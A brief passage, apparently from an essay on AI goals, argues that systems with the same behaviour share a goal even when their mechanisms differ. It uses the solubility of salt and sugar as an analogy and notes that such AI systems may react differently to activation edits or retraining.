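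If two systems would behave alike throughout the stated range, it seems best to say that both have the goal and to describe their mechanisms separately. Chemists call both salt and sugar soluble in water, even though salt separates into charged ions and sugar doesn't. Because of that difference, only the salt solution conducts electricity well. Likewise, two AI systems with the same goal may respond very differently when a developer edits their activations or retrains them.
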